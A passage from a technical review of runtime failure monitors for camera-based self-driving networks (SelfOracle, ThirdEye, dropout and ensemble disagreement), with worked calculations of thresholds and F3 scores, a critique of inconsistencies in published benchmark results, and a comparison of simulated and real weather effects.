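This score reacts more strongly to a change in light than to scattered drops. In the earlier example, darkness reduced the road's brightness from 90 to 18 and the grass's from 150 to 30, on a scale of 255. Suppose the autoencoder receives the dark image and returns the sunny version. With brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the squared error is 0.08 for the road and 0.22 for the grass, or 0.15 on average if each fills half the image. If raindrops instead cover 5 percent of a sunny image and change each covered pixel by 0.5, they add 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 to the error. A real autoencoder would rebuild neither image this exactly, but the example shows why an altered sky could set off SelfOracle more easily than rain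 in sunshine.

The autoencoder must also rebuild unfamiliar images poorly enough to trigger an alarm. One of several designs that Stocco and colleagues tried, a convolutional autoencoder, raised no alarms at the stricter of their two thresholds. It may have rebuilt images of rain and darkness almost as well as images of sunshine.

A single odd image seldom affects the driving, so SelfOracle averages the errors of the last k images before deciding whether to warn.

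### Setting the threshold

The researchers could not choose a threshold by studying failures, because a monitor for unexpected conditions cannot have examples of them in advance. They chose an acceptable rate of false alarms in sunshine instead, and fitted a gamma distribution to the nominal reconstruction errors. This distribution covers only positive values and has a long tail on the right. It roughly describes a sum of many squared errors when each error follows a bell curve. Its density is

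f(x) = β^α × x^(α−1) × e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

where α is the shape, β is the rate, and Γ(α) equals (α − 1)! when α is a whole number. If F(x) is the share of nominal errors at or below x, the threshold for a false-alarm rate ε is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

In the paper's example, α is 15 and β is 392, so the average error is 15/392 ≈ 0.038. The paper does not list the resulting thresholds, but each can be calculated by dividing the value for 2α = 30 degrees of freedom in a standard chi-squared table by 2β = 784.

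| Accepted false alarms | Chi-squared value | Threshold θ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.77 | 0.056 |
| 1% | 50.89 | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 59.70 | 0.076 |

SelfOracle warns when the score rises above θ, although one sentence in the paper reverses the inequality. In the raindrop example, the drops would have to cover about 11 percent of the image to raise an average error of 0.038 above the 1 percent threshold.

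A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is high for everyday driving. A monitor that makes one decision a second would warn three times a minute on a sunny road. One false alarm an hour would require a rate of about 0.03 percent. Grewal and colleagues tested thresholds as strict as 0.001 percent, or one false alarm in roughly 28 hours of one-second decisions. But their sunny comparison data was one lap per benchmark, and a 90-second lap contains only 90 decisions. A threshold that strict therefore depends almost entirely on whether the gamma curve has the right shape far beyond the observed scores.

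The chosen false-alarm rate also applies only to sunshine. With the 5 percent threshold, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder, the type used in later comparisons, gave false alarms in 4.6 percent of nominal windows. In unfamiliar weather, it gave them in 11.9 percent of the windows that did not lead to a failure. With the 1 percent threshold, the figures were 0.2 and 5.2 percent. The 0.2 percent may be so low because SelfOracle takes its threshold from single images but compares it with an average, which varies less. ThirdEye avoids this mismatch by combining the scores in each window before fitting the distribution.

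Newer statistical methods have a similar limitation. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps the chance of missing an unsafe planned path below a level the user chooses. The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples used to set up the monitor come from the same distribution as the situations where it is used, so it would not apply in a snowstorm if the examples came from sunny roads.

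### ThirdEye: which pixels affect the steering

ThirdEye analyses how the driving network uses the image. For each pixel, it calculates how much a small change would alter the steering angle, which is the derivative of the network's output f with respect to its input x:

h(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂x

The result is called an attention map. In Stocco and colleagues' example, the map of a network driving normally has two bright clusters, one along each side of the lane. A few seconds before a failure, part of the brightness has moved to the background.

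These derivatives can jump sharply between almost identical images. ThirdEye therefore uses a method called SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to copies of the image and averages their maps:

ĥ(x) = (1/n) × Σ h(x + noise)

Stocco and colleagues used 20 copies and a noise level of 20 percent. They then reduced each map to a single number in one of three ways:

- the average brightness of the map
- the average change from the previous map
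- the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on attention maps from nominal driving

The average can miss a change in what the network relies on, because it doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are. For example, a map might be divided into four blocks: left lane edge, right lane edge, trees and sky. If their brightness changes from (8, 8, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 8, 8), the network has stopped relying on the road, but the average is still 4.

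As printed, the formula for the second score has the same problem. It averages the signed pixel-by-pixel differences between the current map and the previous one. In the example these are −8, −8, +8 and +8, which average to zero. The score therefore equals the change in the first score and adds no information about location. Averaging the absolute differences would give 8 instead. The published program may do this, since the paper describes all the scores as strictly positive, and signed differences can be negative. The third score can detect the move because an autoencoder trained on bright lane edges should rebuild bright trees and sky badly.

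ThirdEye then takes either the mean or the maximum of the scores in each window. If nine images score 0.04 and one scores 0.09, the mean is 0.045 and the maximum is 0.09. The maximum catches a brief disturbance that the mean hides, but a single odd image can also cause a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher. If the ten images are independent, a false alarm rate of 5 percent per window requires that each image exceed the threshold only 1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.5 percent of the time. With SelfOracle's gamma distribution, that would raise the threshold from 0.056 to about 0.068. The maximum worked better in the ThirdEye tests, and Grewal and colleagues used only the maximum.

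### Dropout and ensembles: measuring disagreement

Grewal and colleagues obtained several steering predictions for the same image and used their disagreement as the warning score. If the predictions are y₁ to y_N, the mean and variance are

μ = (1/N) × Σ yₙ

σ² = (1/N) × Σ (yₙ − μ)²

The mean of the predictions can serve as the steering command and their variance as the monitor's score. The two methods tested differ in where the predictions come from.

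Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network. Dropout switches off random neurons, normally only during training. This method keeps dropout on while the network drives, so each pass over the same image gives a slightly different steering angle. Grewal and colleagues added dropout layers throughout DAVE-2 and found that switching off 5 percent of neurons worked best, with 32, 64 or 128 passes per image. At rates above 40 percent, the network could not complete a lap.

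A deep ensemble uses several networks with the same design and training images but different random starting values. They learn to steer similarly on sunny roads, where the training data constrain them, but may differ on images unlike any they have learned from. Here are three invented cases in which the correct angle is 3 degrees:

| Situation | Five predicted angles (degrees) | Mean | Variance |
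|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| Snow, networks disagree | −4, 1, 3, 6, 9 | 3.0 | 19.6 |
| Snow, networks share an error | 10.8, 10.9, 11.0, 11.1, 11.2 | 11.0 | 0.02 |

The variance gives a warning in the second case, where the average command is correct, but not in the third, where the car is about to steer too far. Networks trained on the same sunny images could easily make the same error. For instance, if fog hides the next bend, all five might steer straight ahead.

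Grewal and colleagues applied their own networks to recordings from the earlier benchmarks, so the networks that disagreed were apparently not the ones that had driven. This matters most for the mutants, because a sound ensemble can detect only the unusual views that a mutant's bad driving produces, not the fault inside the mutant. If the ensemble's average steered the car, the disagreement would come from the networks in control.

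### Computing cost

To warn in time, each monitor must process images as fast as the camera captures them. Grewal and colleagues timed the monitors on 11,031 images, using an eight-core desktop processor and no graphics card.

| Monitor | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 2.5 ms | Not reported |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 17.7 ms | 1.37 GB |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 ms | 27.6 GB |
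| Dropout, 32 passes | 13.6 ms | 0.64 GB |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 46.9 ms | Not reported |
| ThirdEye | About 260 ms | 7.3 GB |

The ThirdEye time in the table is estimated from Grewal and colleagues' statement that it was 105 times slower than deep ensembles, assuming they meant the five-network version. At 10 images a second, a monitor has 100 milliseconds for each image, so ThirdEye would fall behind on this machine unless it skipped some. Its 20 gradient calculations per image explain only part of the delay, since 128 dropout passes took less than 50 milliseconds. A faster implementation or a graphics card might make it practical.

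The memory figures may also reflect the software more than the methods. One copy of DAVE-2 takes up about 4.7 megabytes. The 27.6 gigabytes reported for an autoencoder is surprisingly large and may include test images held in memory.

### Unusual does not mean dangerous

Whether a steering error is dangerous depends on the car's speed, the width of the road and the car's distance from the edge. None of these scores measures those factors directly, so each can raise false alarms and miss real danger.

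| Monitor | What it detects | Possible false alarm | Possible missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | An image unlike the sunny ones | A dark sky above a clearly visible road | A faulty network on a sunny bend |
| ThirdEye | An unusual attention map | Steering correctly by a crash barrier instead of a lane line | The usual pixels producing the wrong angle |
| Dropout and ensembles | Differing predictions | Several safe angles on a wide road | An error shared by all predictions |

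This weakness can go unnoticed in a weather benchmark, because the images become unusual as the driving gets worse. Stocco and colleagues found that SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to the failure. They warned that this could be partly because the weather intensified gradually.

An image monitor can sometimes warn of failures that have nothing to do with weather. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested a small physical car with darkened or blurred images, biased steering and delayed processing. Biased steering does not alter the images directly, but it pushes the car off course until the camera records unfamiliar views. Reconstruction error therefore captured most of the steering and delay faults too. However, the car must already have begun to drift, which leaves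 less time for a warning.

Tests on real recordings support the distinction between unusual inputs and errors. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared two monitors for LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. Both used the same internal features, but one measured how unusual the features were, while the other learned from examples of mapping errors. The first ranked a frame with a large error above one without it 72.9 percent of the time, and the second did so 77.3 percent of the time. Unusual features were a useful but imperfect sign of error. The test did not show whether these errors would lead to a crash, because the network's output could not affect the recorded driving.

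### Learning from failures in simulated weather

A monitor can instead learn from recorded failures which internal signals precede them. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this in CARLA, on routes covering several towns and kinds of weather. They tested three driving networks, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, that keep separate internal descriptions of other road users, the car itself and the map. Each description is a set of vectors, or lists of numbers.

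The monitor multiplies each vector by learned weights to get a risk value ℓ. It then combines all N values into a score between 0 and 1:

g = log((1/N) × Σ e^ℓ), score = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

This lets one high risk value raise the score even when the rest are low. Suppose one vector has a risk value of 6 and 99 others have −4. A plain average would be −3.9, which gives a score of 0.02, but the formula above gives 0.80.

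During training, the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route counted as dangerous. The table shows results on routes kept out of training, with false alarms limited to 5 percent of images not counted as dangerous. Liang and colleagues count a missed failure as zero seconds of warning, so dividing their average warning time by the share of failures foreseen gives the approximate warning time for those failures.

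| Driving network | Failures foreseen | Average lead, counting misses as zero | Average lead when warned | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 0.70 s | 1.4 s | 2.7% |
| UniAD | 73% | 1.12 s | 1.6 s | 0.2% |
| VAD | 71% | 1.23 s | 1.7 s | 1.6% |

The thresholds for these results were chosen using the test routes, which would be impossible in a real car. When thresholds were fixed beforehand, they carried over fairly well, with false-alarm rates of 2.7 to 6.4 percent on 220 new routes.

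The car's own planned movement was the most important input to the DriveTransformer monitor. Removing it on the new routes reduced the share of failures predicted from 68 to 41 percent. Removing information about other road users reduced the share only to 63 percent, and removing the map reduced it to 67 percent. This fits the view that danger depends on what the car is about to do as well as on its surroundings.

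It is less clear that a monitor needs access to the network's internals. The monitors that Liang and colleagues used for comparison judged planned paths and traffic by fixed formulas and, as described, did not learn from failures, so some of the new monitor's advantage could come from training on failures. In the lane-mapping test by Advani and colleagues, a trained monitor that used only the network's output reached 82.5 percent on the same ranking measure, and adding internal features brought no clear improvement.

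Liang and colleagues do not report results by weather, so their monitor might work well in clear conditions and badly in rain. To find out, they could train it only on failures in clear weather and test it in different levels of rain and fog.

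## Do monitors catch failures equally well in extreme and moderate weather?

The published scores conflict. In the ThirdEye tests, SelfOracle, which detects unfamiliar images, scored far worse in extreme weather than in moderate weather. When Grewal and colleagues measured it again on the same sets, it scored better in extreme weather. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers counted failures and false alarms.

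### Strange weather that the car handles

In the original tests by Stocco and colleagues, SelfOracle gave a timely warning in 405 of 526 failure windows, or 77 percent, with the threshold set for a 5 percent false alarm rate in sunshine.

The monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.6 percent in sunshine to 11.9 percent in unfamiliar weather, so only 28 percent of its warnings in unfamiliar weather were correct. If the rate had stayed at 4.6 percent, about half would have been correct.

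Stocco and colleagues expected this gap because their altered tracks look different from the sunny ones even when the weather is too mild to make the car fail.

The share of correct warnings also depends on how often the car fails, as the results for the three driving networks show:

| Driving network | Failure windows as a share of all windows | Failures foreseen | False alarms in safe windows | Warnings that were right |
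|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 7.9% | 76% | 13.4% | 33% |
| Epoch | 8.4% | 76% | 14.5% | 32% |
| Chauffeur | 2.9% | 81% | 9.6% | 20% |

SelfOracle did best on Chauffeur by both of the usual measures, but a smaller share of its warnings was correct, simply because Chauffeur had fewer failures to predict. A larger share of a monitor's warnings will be false when the car drives better.

A stricter threshold helped little. At the 1 percent setting, SelfOracle predicted 56 percent of failures, and 32 percent of its warnings were correct. That share was four percentage points higher than at the looser threshold, but SelfOracle missed 111 more failures.

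The 11.9 percent figure may also understate how long the alarm was on. Stocco and colleagues assumed that the first false alarm would trigger a response, so they did not count later ones in the same unbroken series. The results cover 16,242 safe windows for the convolutional autoencoder, which raised no alarms at the 1 percent setting, but only 8,649 for SelfOracle's usual autoencoder at the 5 percent setting. If the missing 7,593 windows were all repeated false alarms, the alarm was on in 53 percent of safe windows. A driver who hears one short warning might count it as a single false alarm, but a car that slows down whenever the alarm is on would then be slowed for about half of its safe driving time.

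The count also leaves out some failures. The recovery period, the warning window and the time to react add up to 140 images, so a car that left the road again within about 12 to 14 seconds added no failure window. This probably explains why the 765 recorded failures produced only 526 windows. The 77 percent result is weak evidence about failures in quick succession, which could happen when a car restarts in the same heavy rain.

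The gradual weather may also have made early warning look easy, as Stocco and colleagues cautioned. If rain takes 30 seconds to build to its heaviest, a car that fails at that point was already in rain of about 80 percent of that intensity six seconds earlier, and the images would have looked almost as unfamiliar then. A sudden change, such as driving out of a tunnel into a snowstorm, would be a harder test.

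### The ThirdEye scores

For *ThirdEye*, Stocco and colleagues compared their attention-map monitor with SelfOracle on the extreme, moderate and mutant sets. They combined recall, the share of failures foreseen, with precision in a single score:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

The score favours recall heavily. A monitor with 30 percent precision and 100 percent recall gets 81 percent, while one with 100 percent precision and 30 percent recall gets 32 percent. The researchers chose this weighting because a missed failure is more dangerous than a false alarm.

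The table gives precision, recall and F3 in that order, as percentages. The ThirdEye columns use its frame-change score, which measures how the attention map changes from one image to the next. Both monitors combined the scores in each one-second window by taking either the maximum or the mean.

| Set | Seconds before failure | ThirdEye, maximum | SelfOracle, maximum | ThirdEye, mean | SelfOracle, mean |
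|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 1 | 30 / 100 / 80 | 24 / 90 / 33 | 19 / 58 / 54 | 20 / 79 / 33 |
| Extreme | 2 | 29 / 100 / 80 | 24 / 92 / 32 | 21 / 64 / 55 | 16 / 68 / 32 |
| Extreme | 3 | 30 / 100 / 80 | 20 / 77 / 33 | 24 / 71 / 62 | 16 / 68 / 33 |
| Extreme | Average | 30 / 100 / 80 | 23 / 87 / 33 | 21 / 64 / 57 | 17 / 71 / 33 |
| Moderate | 1 | 35 / 99 / 83 | 24 / 100 / 75 | 27 / 65 / 56 | 24 / 100 / 75 |
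| Moderate | 2 | 33 / 96 / 80 | 23 / 100 / 72 | 22 / 46 / 40 | 22 / 92 / 65 |
| Moderate | 3 | 33 / 94 / 78 | 23 / 93 / 59 | 25 / 49 / 44 | 18 / 72 / 45 |
| Moderate | Average | 34 / 96 / 80 | 23 / 98 / 69 | 25 / 53 / 47 | 21 / 88 / 62 |
| Mutants | 1 | 70 / 100 / 96 | 57 / 97 / 90 | 75 / 99 / 95 | 41 / 59 / 56 |
| Mutants | 2 | 70 / 99 / 95 | 47 / 70 / 66 | 70 / 80 / 78 | 6 / 9 / 9 |
| Mutants | 3 | 69 / 100 / 96 | 40 / 54 / 52 | 64 / 67 / 66 | 1 / 3 / 2 |
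| Mutants | Average | 69 / 100 / 96 | 48 / 74 / 69 | 70 / 82 / 80 | 16 / 24 / 22 |

With maximum scores, ThirdEye had an average F3 of 80 in both kinds of weather. With mean scores, it did better in extreme weather (57) than in moderate weather (47). Using the attention map's average brightness as the attention score gave 81 in extreme weather and 72 in moderate weather, while using an autoencoder trained on attention maps gave 79 and 82.

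SelfOracle has an F3 of 33 in extreme weather and 69 in moderate weather. The lower score in extreme weather would be surprising for a monitor that reacts to unfamiliar images, because the images in the extreme set are darker and less familiar.

### The score of 33 does not fit the formula

SelfOracle's precision and recall were similar in the two weather sets. Putting the extreme figures into the formula gives much higher F3 scores than the published ones:

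| Window | Seconds before failure | Published F3 | F3 from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 33 | 71 |
| Maximum | 2 | 32 | 72 |
| Maximum | 3 | 33 | 60 |
| Mean | 1 | 33 | 61 |
| Mean | 2 | 32 | 51 |
| Mean | 3 | 33 | 51 |

For the extreme set, the formula gives 68 from the average precision of 23 and recall of 87. For the moderate set, it gives 74, while the published score is 69. Using the recalculated scores for both sets reduces SelfOracle's apparent disadvantage in extreme weather from 36 points to 6.

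Stocco and colleagues averaged their results over conditions, which could explain part of the difference, because an average of F3 scores can be much lower than the F3 score calculated from average precision and recall. Suppose a monitor predicts every failure in two runs, with a precision of 5 percent in one and 95 percent in the other. Its F3 scores are 34 and 99, which average 67, but its average precision of 50 percent gives an F3 score of 91.

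However, the runs would have to be very uneven to turn 68 into 33. For example, SelfOracle would need to raise no false alarms in about a quarter of the runs where it worked, and around fifty false alarms for every correct warning in the rest. This is hard to believe, because a 90-second lap has only 90 one-second windows.

Averaging over runs can't explain another entry either. On the extreme set, ThirdEye's autoencoder score has a precision of 27, a recall of 89 and a published F3 of 79, but the formula gives 72 for that precision and recall. Because F3 is a weighted harmonic mean, averaging it over runs can make it lower than the formula's result but never higher. The researchers may have left some runs out of one average but not another.

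The published SelfOracle column also stays at 32 or 33 in every row, for both kinds of window, even though recall ranges from 68 to 92. A copying error would explain this, but only the original results could confirm it.

Two of the main claims in *ThirdEye* depend on SelfOracle's F3 in extreme weather. Stocco and colleagues report that ThirdEye's F3 was 142 percent higher than SelfOracle's in those conditions, at 80 compared with 33. If SelfOracle's F3 was 68, the difference is 18 percent. They also report an overall advantage of 49 percent for ThirdEye, based on averages of 85 and 57 over the three sets. Replacing only the 33 with 68 reduces that advantage to about 24 percent.

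### Where did the false alarms come from?

Stocco and colleagues also contradict themselves about how they measured precision. When describing their method, they say they counted false alarms in the sunny runs, but when presenting the results, they say they measured precision in anomalous conditions and that this is why it falls below 95 percent. They were also wrong to expect 95 percent precision, because the threshold controls the share of safe windows that pass without an alarm, not the share of alarms that are correct.

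A rough calculation favours the sunny runs. In a 90-second sunny lap, a 5 percent false-alarm rate produces about 4.5 false alarms. An average weather run had 2.3 failures. If ThirdEye foresaw all of them, and the researchers set the same 4.5 false alarms against each run, its precision would be

2.3 / (2.3 + 4.5) = 34%

The same calculation gives 72 percent for a mutant run, which averages 11.5 failures. The published figures are 30 and 34 percent for the two weather sets and 69 percent for the mutants. The match is close but depends on the assumed lap length.

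If this reading is correct, precision is higher on mutants because they have more failures, not because the warnings are better. The weather results would also not penalise false alarms in harmless weather. A simple light sensor that warned whenever the scene was darker than on the sunny lap would predict every failure under a dark sky with no false alarms recorded, but it would predict none in the moderate set, where the light stays sunny. A monitor could therefore score highly on the extreme set by recognising darkness, without detecting whether the car was in danger.

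Stocco and colleagues did count SelfOracle's false alarms in unfamiliar weather, which makes those older results more useful on this point. But the results do not separate false alarms by type or strength of weather, so they cannot show whether light rain caused more than a dark sky did.

Some detectors are meant to flag images that differ from the training data, whether or not the car fails. Yang, Kaur and colleagues describe one in *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. It stores representative training images and measures how closely each new image resembles them. They use it in CARLA with an emergency-braking system and an end-to-end driving system, and consider changes in precipitation and light, among others. If the training images contained no drizzle, the detector should raise an alarm in drizzle even if the car drives perfectly,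 while a failure monitor should stay silent.

This detector too would probably react more to darkness than to fog. It builds on a similarity measure that compares, among other things, the brightness and contrast of two images. Leaving out small constants, each of these two comparisons has the form

2ab / (a² + b²)

where a and b are the values for the two images. Cutting all brightness to a fifth gives about 0.38 for each, and their product is 0.15, where 1 means identical. Fog that halves the contrast but keeps the average brightness gives 0.8. Yang and colleagues convert the measure into a distance, so the detector's actual scores would differ.

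### The same sets measured again

Grewal and colleagues retested SelfOracle and ThirdEye on the three sets. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, which warn when several steering predictions for one image disagree.

| Monitor | Accepted false alarms | F3, extreme | F3, moderate | F3, mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 1% | 71 | 67 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.1% | 87 | 89 | 93 |
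| Ensemble of 10 | 0.1% | 87 | 93 | 95 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| SelfOracle | 1% | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| ThirdEye | 5% | 66 | 47 | 84 |

Of the two older monitors, SelfOracle now beats ThirdEye in both weather sets, which reverses their earlier ranking in bad weather. It loses only on the mutants. These F3 scores also agree with the formula to within a few points. That includes SelfOracle's 92 in extreme weather, so the earlier 33 looks even less reliable.

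SelfOracle's threshold accepted 5 percent false alarms in the first study and 1 percent in the second, which could explain some of its improvement. For ThirdEye, Grewal and colleagues kept the same frame-change score, 5 percent threshold and maximum, yet its F3 fell from 80 to 66 in extreme weather and from 80 to 47 in moderate weather. In moderate weather, its recall dropped from 96 to 75 percent and its precision from 34 to 12 percent. Measuring differently thus changed ThirdEye's score by as much as 33 points, more than the difference between many of the monitors.

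Grewal and colleagues attribute the changed results to having sized their windows by each run's actual frame rate instead of using a fixed 15 images. They say in one place that they did this for all three sets, and in another that they did it only for the extreme set. ThirdEye's largest drop was in moderate weather, which fits better with a change to all three sets.

The new windows may also explain why they count 265 failures where Stocco and colleagues counted 349, though they do not say so. At more than 15 images a second, a one-second window now needs more images, so a failure soon after a restart may no longer have enough normal driving before it. The SelfOracle data lost failures in a similar way, with 765 failures giving 526 windows.

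The comparison between the monitors is also biased. Grewal and colleagues chose the best threshold for each monitor after seeing how it performed on these failures, which is impossible for failures that have not happened yet. They also tried 63 versions of dropout and 30 ensembles and reported the best three of each, but tested only one version each of SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Choosing the best of many versions on the test data tends to make a method look better than it is.

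The ensembles performed well at every threshold, so this bias is unlikely to explain their whole lead. But the evidence that they warned "without any false alarms" is weak. Grewal and colleagues give the same two conflicting accounts of where they counted false alarms. If they counted them in a single sunny lap of 90 windows, a threshold that allows false alarms in 0.1 percent of windows should produce only 0.09 on average, so they should expect to see none. Ninety windows without a false alarm are also compatible with a true rate of up to 3.3 percent, or two a minute.

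### Warnings come later in moderate weather

The clearest difference between the weather sets is in how early the warnings came. This table gives the share of failures that each monitor foresaw in the tests by Grewal and colleagues:

| Monitor | Extreme, 1 second before | Moderate, 1 second before | Extreme, 3 seconds before | Moderate, 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 93% | 100% | 96% | 63% |
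| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| SelfOracle | 100% | 98% | 89% | 62% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 87% | 93% | 62% |

One second before the failure, results for the extreme and moderate sets differ by at most seven points. Three seconds before, every monitor does 21 to 33 points worse in moderate weather. At 30 mph, the car covers about 27 metres in the two seconds between these measurements.

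Darkness may explain the difference. A dark sky makes the images unfamiliar long before the car is in trouble, so a monitor that reacts to darkness will already have raised a warning. In moderate weather, the monitor's score may stay below the threshold until the car begins to drift and the camera records an unusual view of the road. If the weather was constant during each moderate run, a rise in the score in those last two seconds would have come from the car's movement rather than from a change in the rain.

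This would mean the early warnings in extreme weather are partly a product of the test. The monitors may have reacted to the darkness rather than the approaching failure. An experimenter could check by counting how often the monitors also gave warnings on dark stretches where the car stayed on the road.

The number of failures limits the precision of the comparison. By ThirdEye's count, the two weather sets together contain about 119 failures. The 27-point difference for SelfOracle would have a margin of error of about 15 points if the failures were split evenly, and about 22 points if 100 were in the extreme set and 20 in the moderate one. The difference is larger than either margin, but the true uncertainty is greater because failures in the same run are not independent. The results from the six monitors are also not six separate confirmations, because all six were tested on the same failures.

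The earlier ThirdEye results do not show the same pattern. With maximum scores, ThirdEye's recall three seconds ahead was 100 percent in extreme weather and 94 percent in moderate weather, while SelfOracle's was 77 percent and 93 percent. The later study is better evidence on this point because it corrected for the frame rate, which strongly affects time measurements. However, two of its three authors also worked on *ThirdEye*, and no independent team has yet settled the disagreement.

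### Failures in ordinary sunshine

The mutants show how an image monitor performs when the weather doesn't make failures easier to detect. In the later tests, SelfOracle predicted 82 percent of mutant failures one second ahead, 49 percent two seconds ahead and 41 percent three seconds ahead. The drop is consistent with SelfOracle reacting mainly to the unusual view once the car has left its normal path. For the mutant that missed a right-hand bend, Stocco and colleagues found that ThirdEye's score rose above its threshold a few seconds before the car left the road, but SelfOracle's did so only afterwards.

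ThirdEye predicted 91 percent of mutant failures three seconds ahead in the later tests, and all of them in its original tests. This is good evidence that its score contains information that the image alone does not, but that information may not be about the coming failure. The researchers set ThirdEye's threshold using the unmutated network, then applied it to the mutants' attention maps. A mutant with a different activation function might have unusual maps for the whole lap, and ThirdEye would then warn almost all the time.

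Stocco and colleagues attribute the steady results to a high level of uncertainty that is always present in the mutants. If they counted false alarms only on the fault-free network's sunny lap, a constant alarm on a mutant would not have added to the count. An engineer could still use such an alarm to learn that the network is faulty before putting it on the road, but a driver could not use it to tell a dangerous bend from a safe one.

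The ensembles predicted 81 to 87 percent of mutant failures three seconds ahead. Their networks apparently did not control the car, so the ensembles must have reacted to the views that the mutants' driving produced, and they did so earlier than SelfOracle.

### Retraining a monitor to give fewer false alarms

A monitor can learn from its own false alarms if something else shows that the car was driving well. Stocco and Tonella tested this with SelfOracle's autoencoder in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They retrained the autoencoder to better reconstruct images that had triggered an alarm while the driving remained good. Nobody had to label the images, because an autoencoder's correct output is the image itself.

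The driving was judged both by how much repeated predictions with dropout disagreed and by how far the car was from the centre of the road. The distance limit was 1.5 metres on the Lake and Mountain tracks and 0.5 metres on the narrower Jungle track.

The preferred method gives more weight in training to images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. Suppose two images have errors of 100 and 400, and each image is weighted by its error. The second then contributes 16 times as much to the training total as the first, instead of 4 times. An alternative method duplicates the badly rebuilt images and removes some of the others. It reduced false alarms less and disturbed more of what the autoencoder had already learned.

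| Autoencoder | False alarms in sunshine, before → after | Rain failures foreseen 3 seconds ahead, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, code of 2 numbers | 156 → 60 | 66% → 72% |
| Larger design, code of 16 numbers | 149 → 3 | 73% → 91% |

The table gives averages over the three tracks, using the weighted method and the distance from the road's centre. False alarms are counts of individual images. The monitor predicted more failures in rain after retraining, which is encouraging because an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct sunny images better might also have reconstructed rainy ones better and missed more failures.

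The original design's results also varied greatly between tracks. Before retraining, it predicted all the rain failures on Lake, 61 percent on Mountain and 36 percent on Jungle. A monitor's score therefore depends on the road as well as the weather, so comparing the extreme and moderate sets could be misleading if they used different tracks.

In their experiment, Stocco and Tonella counted false alarms only in sunshine, and attributed them to views that were rare in the training data. They used rain only to test whether the monitor still predicted failures. A monitor could therefore pass both tests and still give a warning in every light shower that the car could handle safely.

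Their method could be extended to light rain, since a car that stays near the centre of the road shows that the rain is harmless so far. But the monitor might then learn to accept rain in general. Stocco and Tonella acknowledge that including images the car happens to handle well could similarly make the monitor less sensitive to hazards.

The moderate benchmark's ten levels are well suited to testing this. If a network drives safely in up to 40 percent rain and begins to fail at 70 percent, the experimenter could retrain the monitor on false alarms from the lower levels. The experimenter could then run new laps at those levels to see whether the false alarms had stopped, and laps at 70 percent and above to see whether the monitor still predicted the failures. Repeating the test under a dark sky would show whether a monitor retrained in daylight rain can also distinguish nights when the network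 drives safely from nights when it fails.

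## Do failures in rendered weather predict failures on real roads?

All the failures that the monitors had to predict happened in a simulator. Real weather affects a car in ways that a simulator's falling particles and darker sky do not. The most relevant comparisons of simulated and physical driving used small indoor cars. Their results suggest that a failure in simulation is a useful warning, but that a pass is weak evidence that a physical car would also succeed, and that simulated failure rates do not reliably match physical ones.

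### What the rendered weather leaves out

*Choose Your Simulator Wisely* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists the Udacity program as an unmaintained simulator for developing driving policies. It does not include the program among the simulators for realistic sensor data or vehicle dynamics, and bad weather affects both sensors and tyres.

The description by Stocco and colleagues covers changing brightness and falling rain, snow and mist. The table compares it with real weather.

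| Real effect | In the simulator's description? | Test without it is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Drops or snow on the lens | No, the particles fall through the scene | Too easy |
| Reflections from wet asphalt | No | Too easy, with exceptions |
| Glare from oncoming headlights | No | Too easy |
| Light from the car's own headlights | No | Too hard |
| Snow covering the lane markings | No, only falling snow | Too easy |
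| Reduced tyre grip | No | Too easy |
| Effects on lidar and radar | No | Unaffected, because these networks use only a camera |

A drop on the lens stays in place, unlike a drop in the air. If it stays for three seconds, it blurs the same part of 30 images in a row, which could push the steering steadily to one side. The risk depends on the camera's position, since wipers can clear the glass in front of a camera behind the windshield.

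Wet asphalt can reflect the sky or a lamp and hide the lane markings. But a wet road is also darker, so a white line may stand out more clearly against it, and leaving wet surfaces out of the simulation can then make the test too hard.

Snow on the ground hides lane lines and road edges that falling snow leaves visible. In the earlier example, the road had a brightness of 90 and the grass 150. Under a layer of snow, both might be close to 240, and the edge between them would almost disappear. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) says that Tesla's Autopilot has difficulty with covered lane lines. It also shows a lane-keeping system that steered too far while the car was skidding on a snowy highway.

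A car can hold a bend of radius r at speed v only if

v² / r ≤ μg

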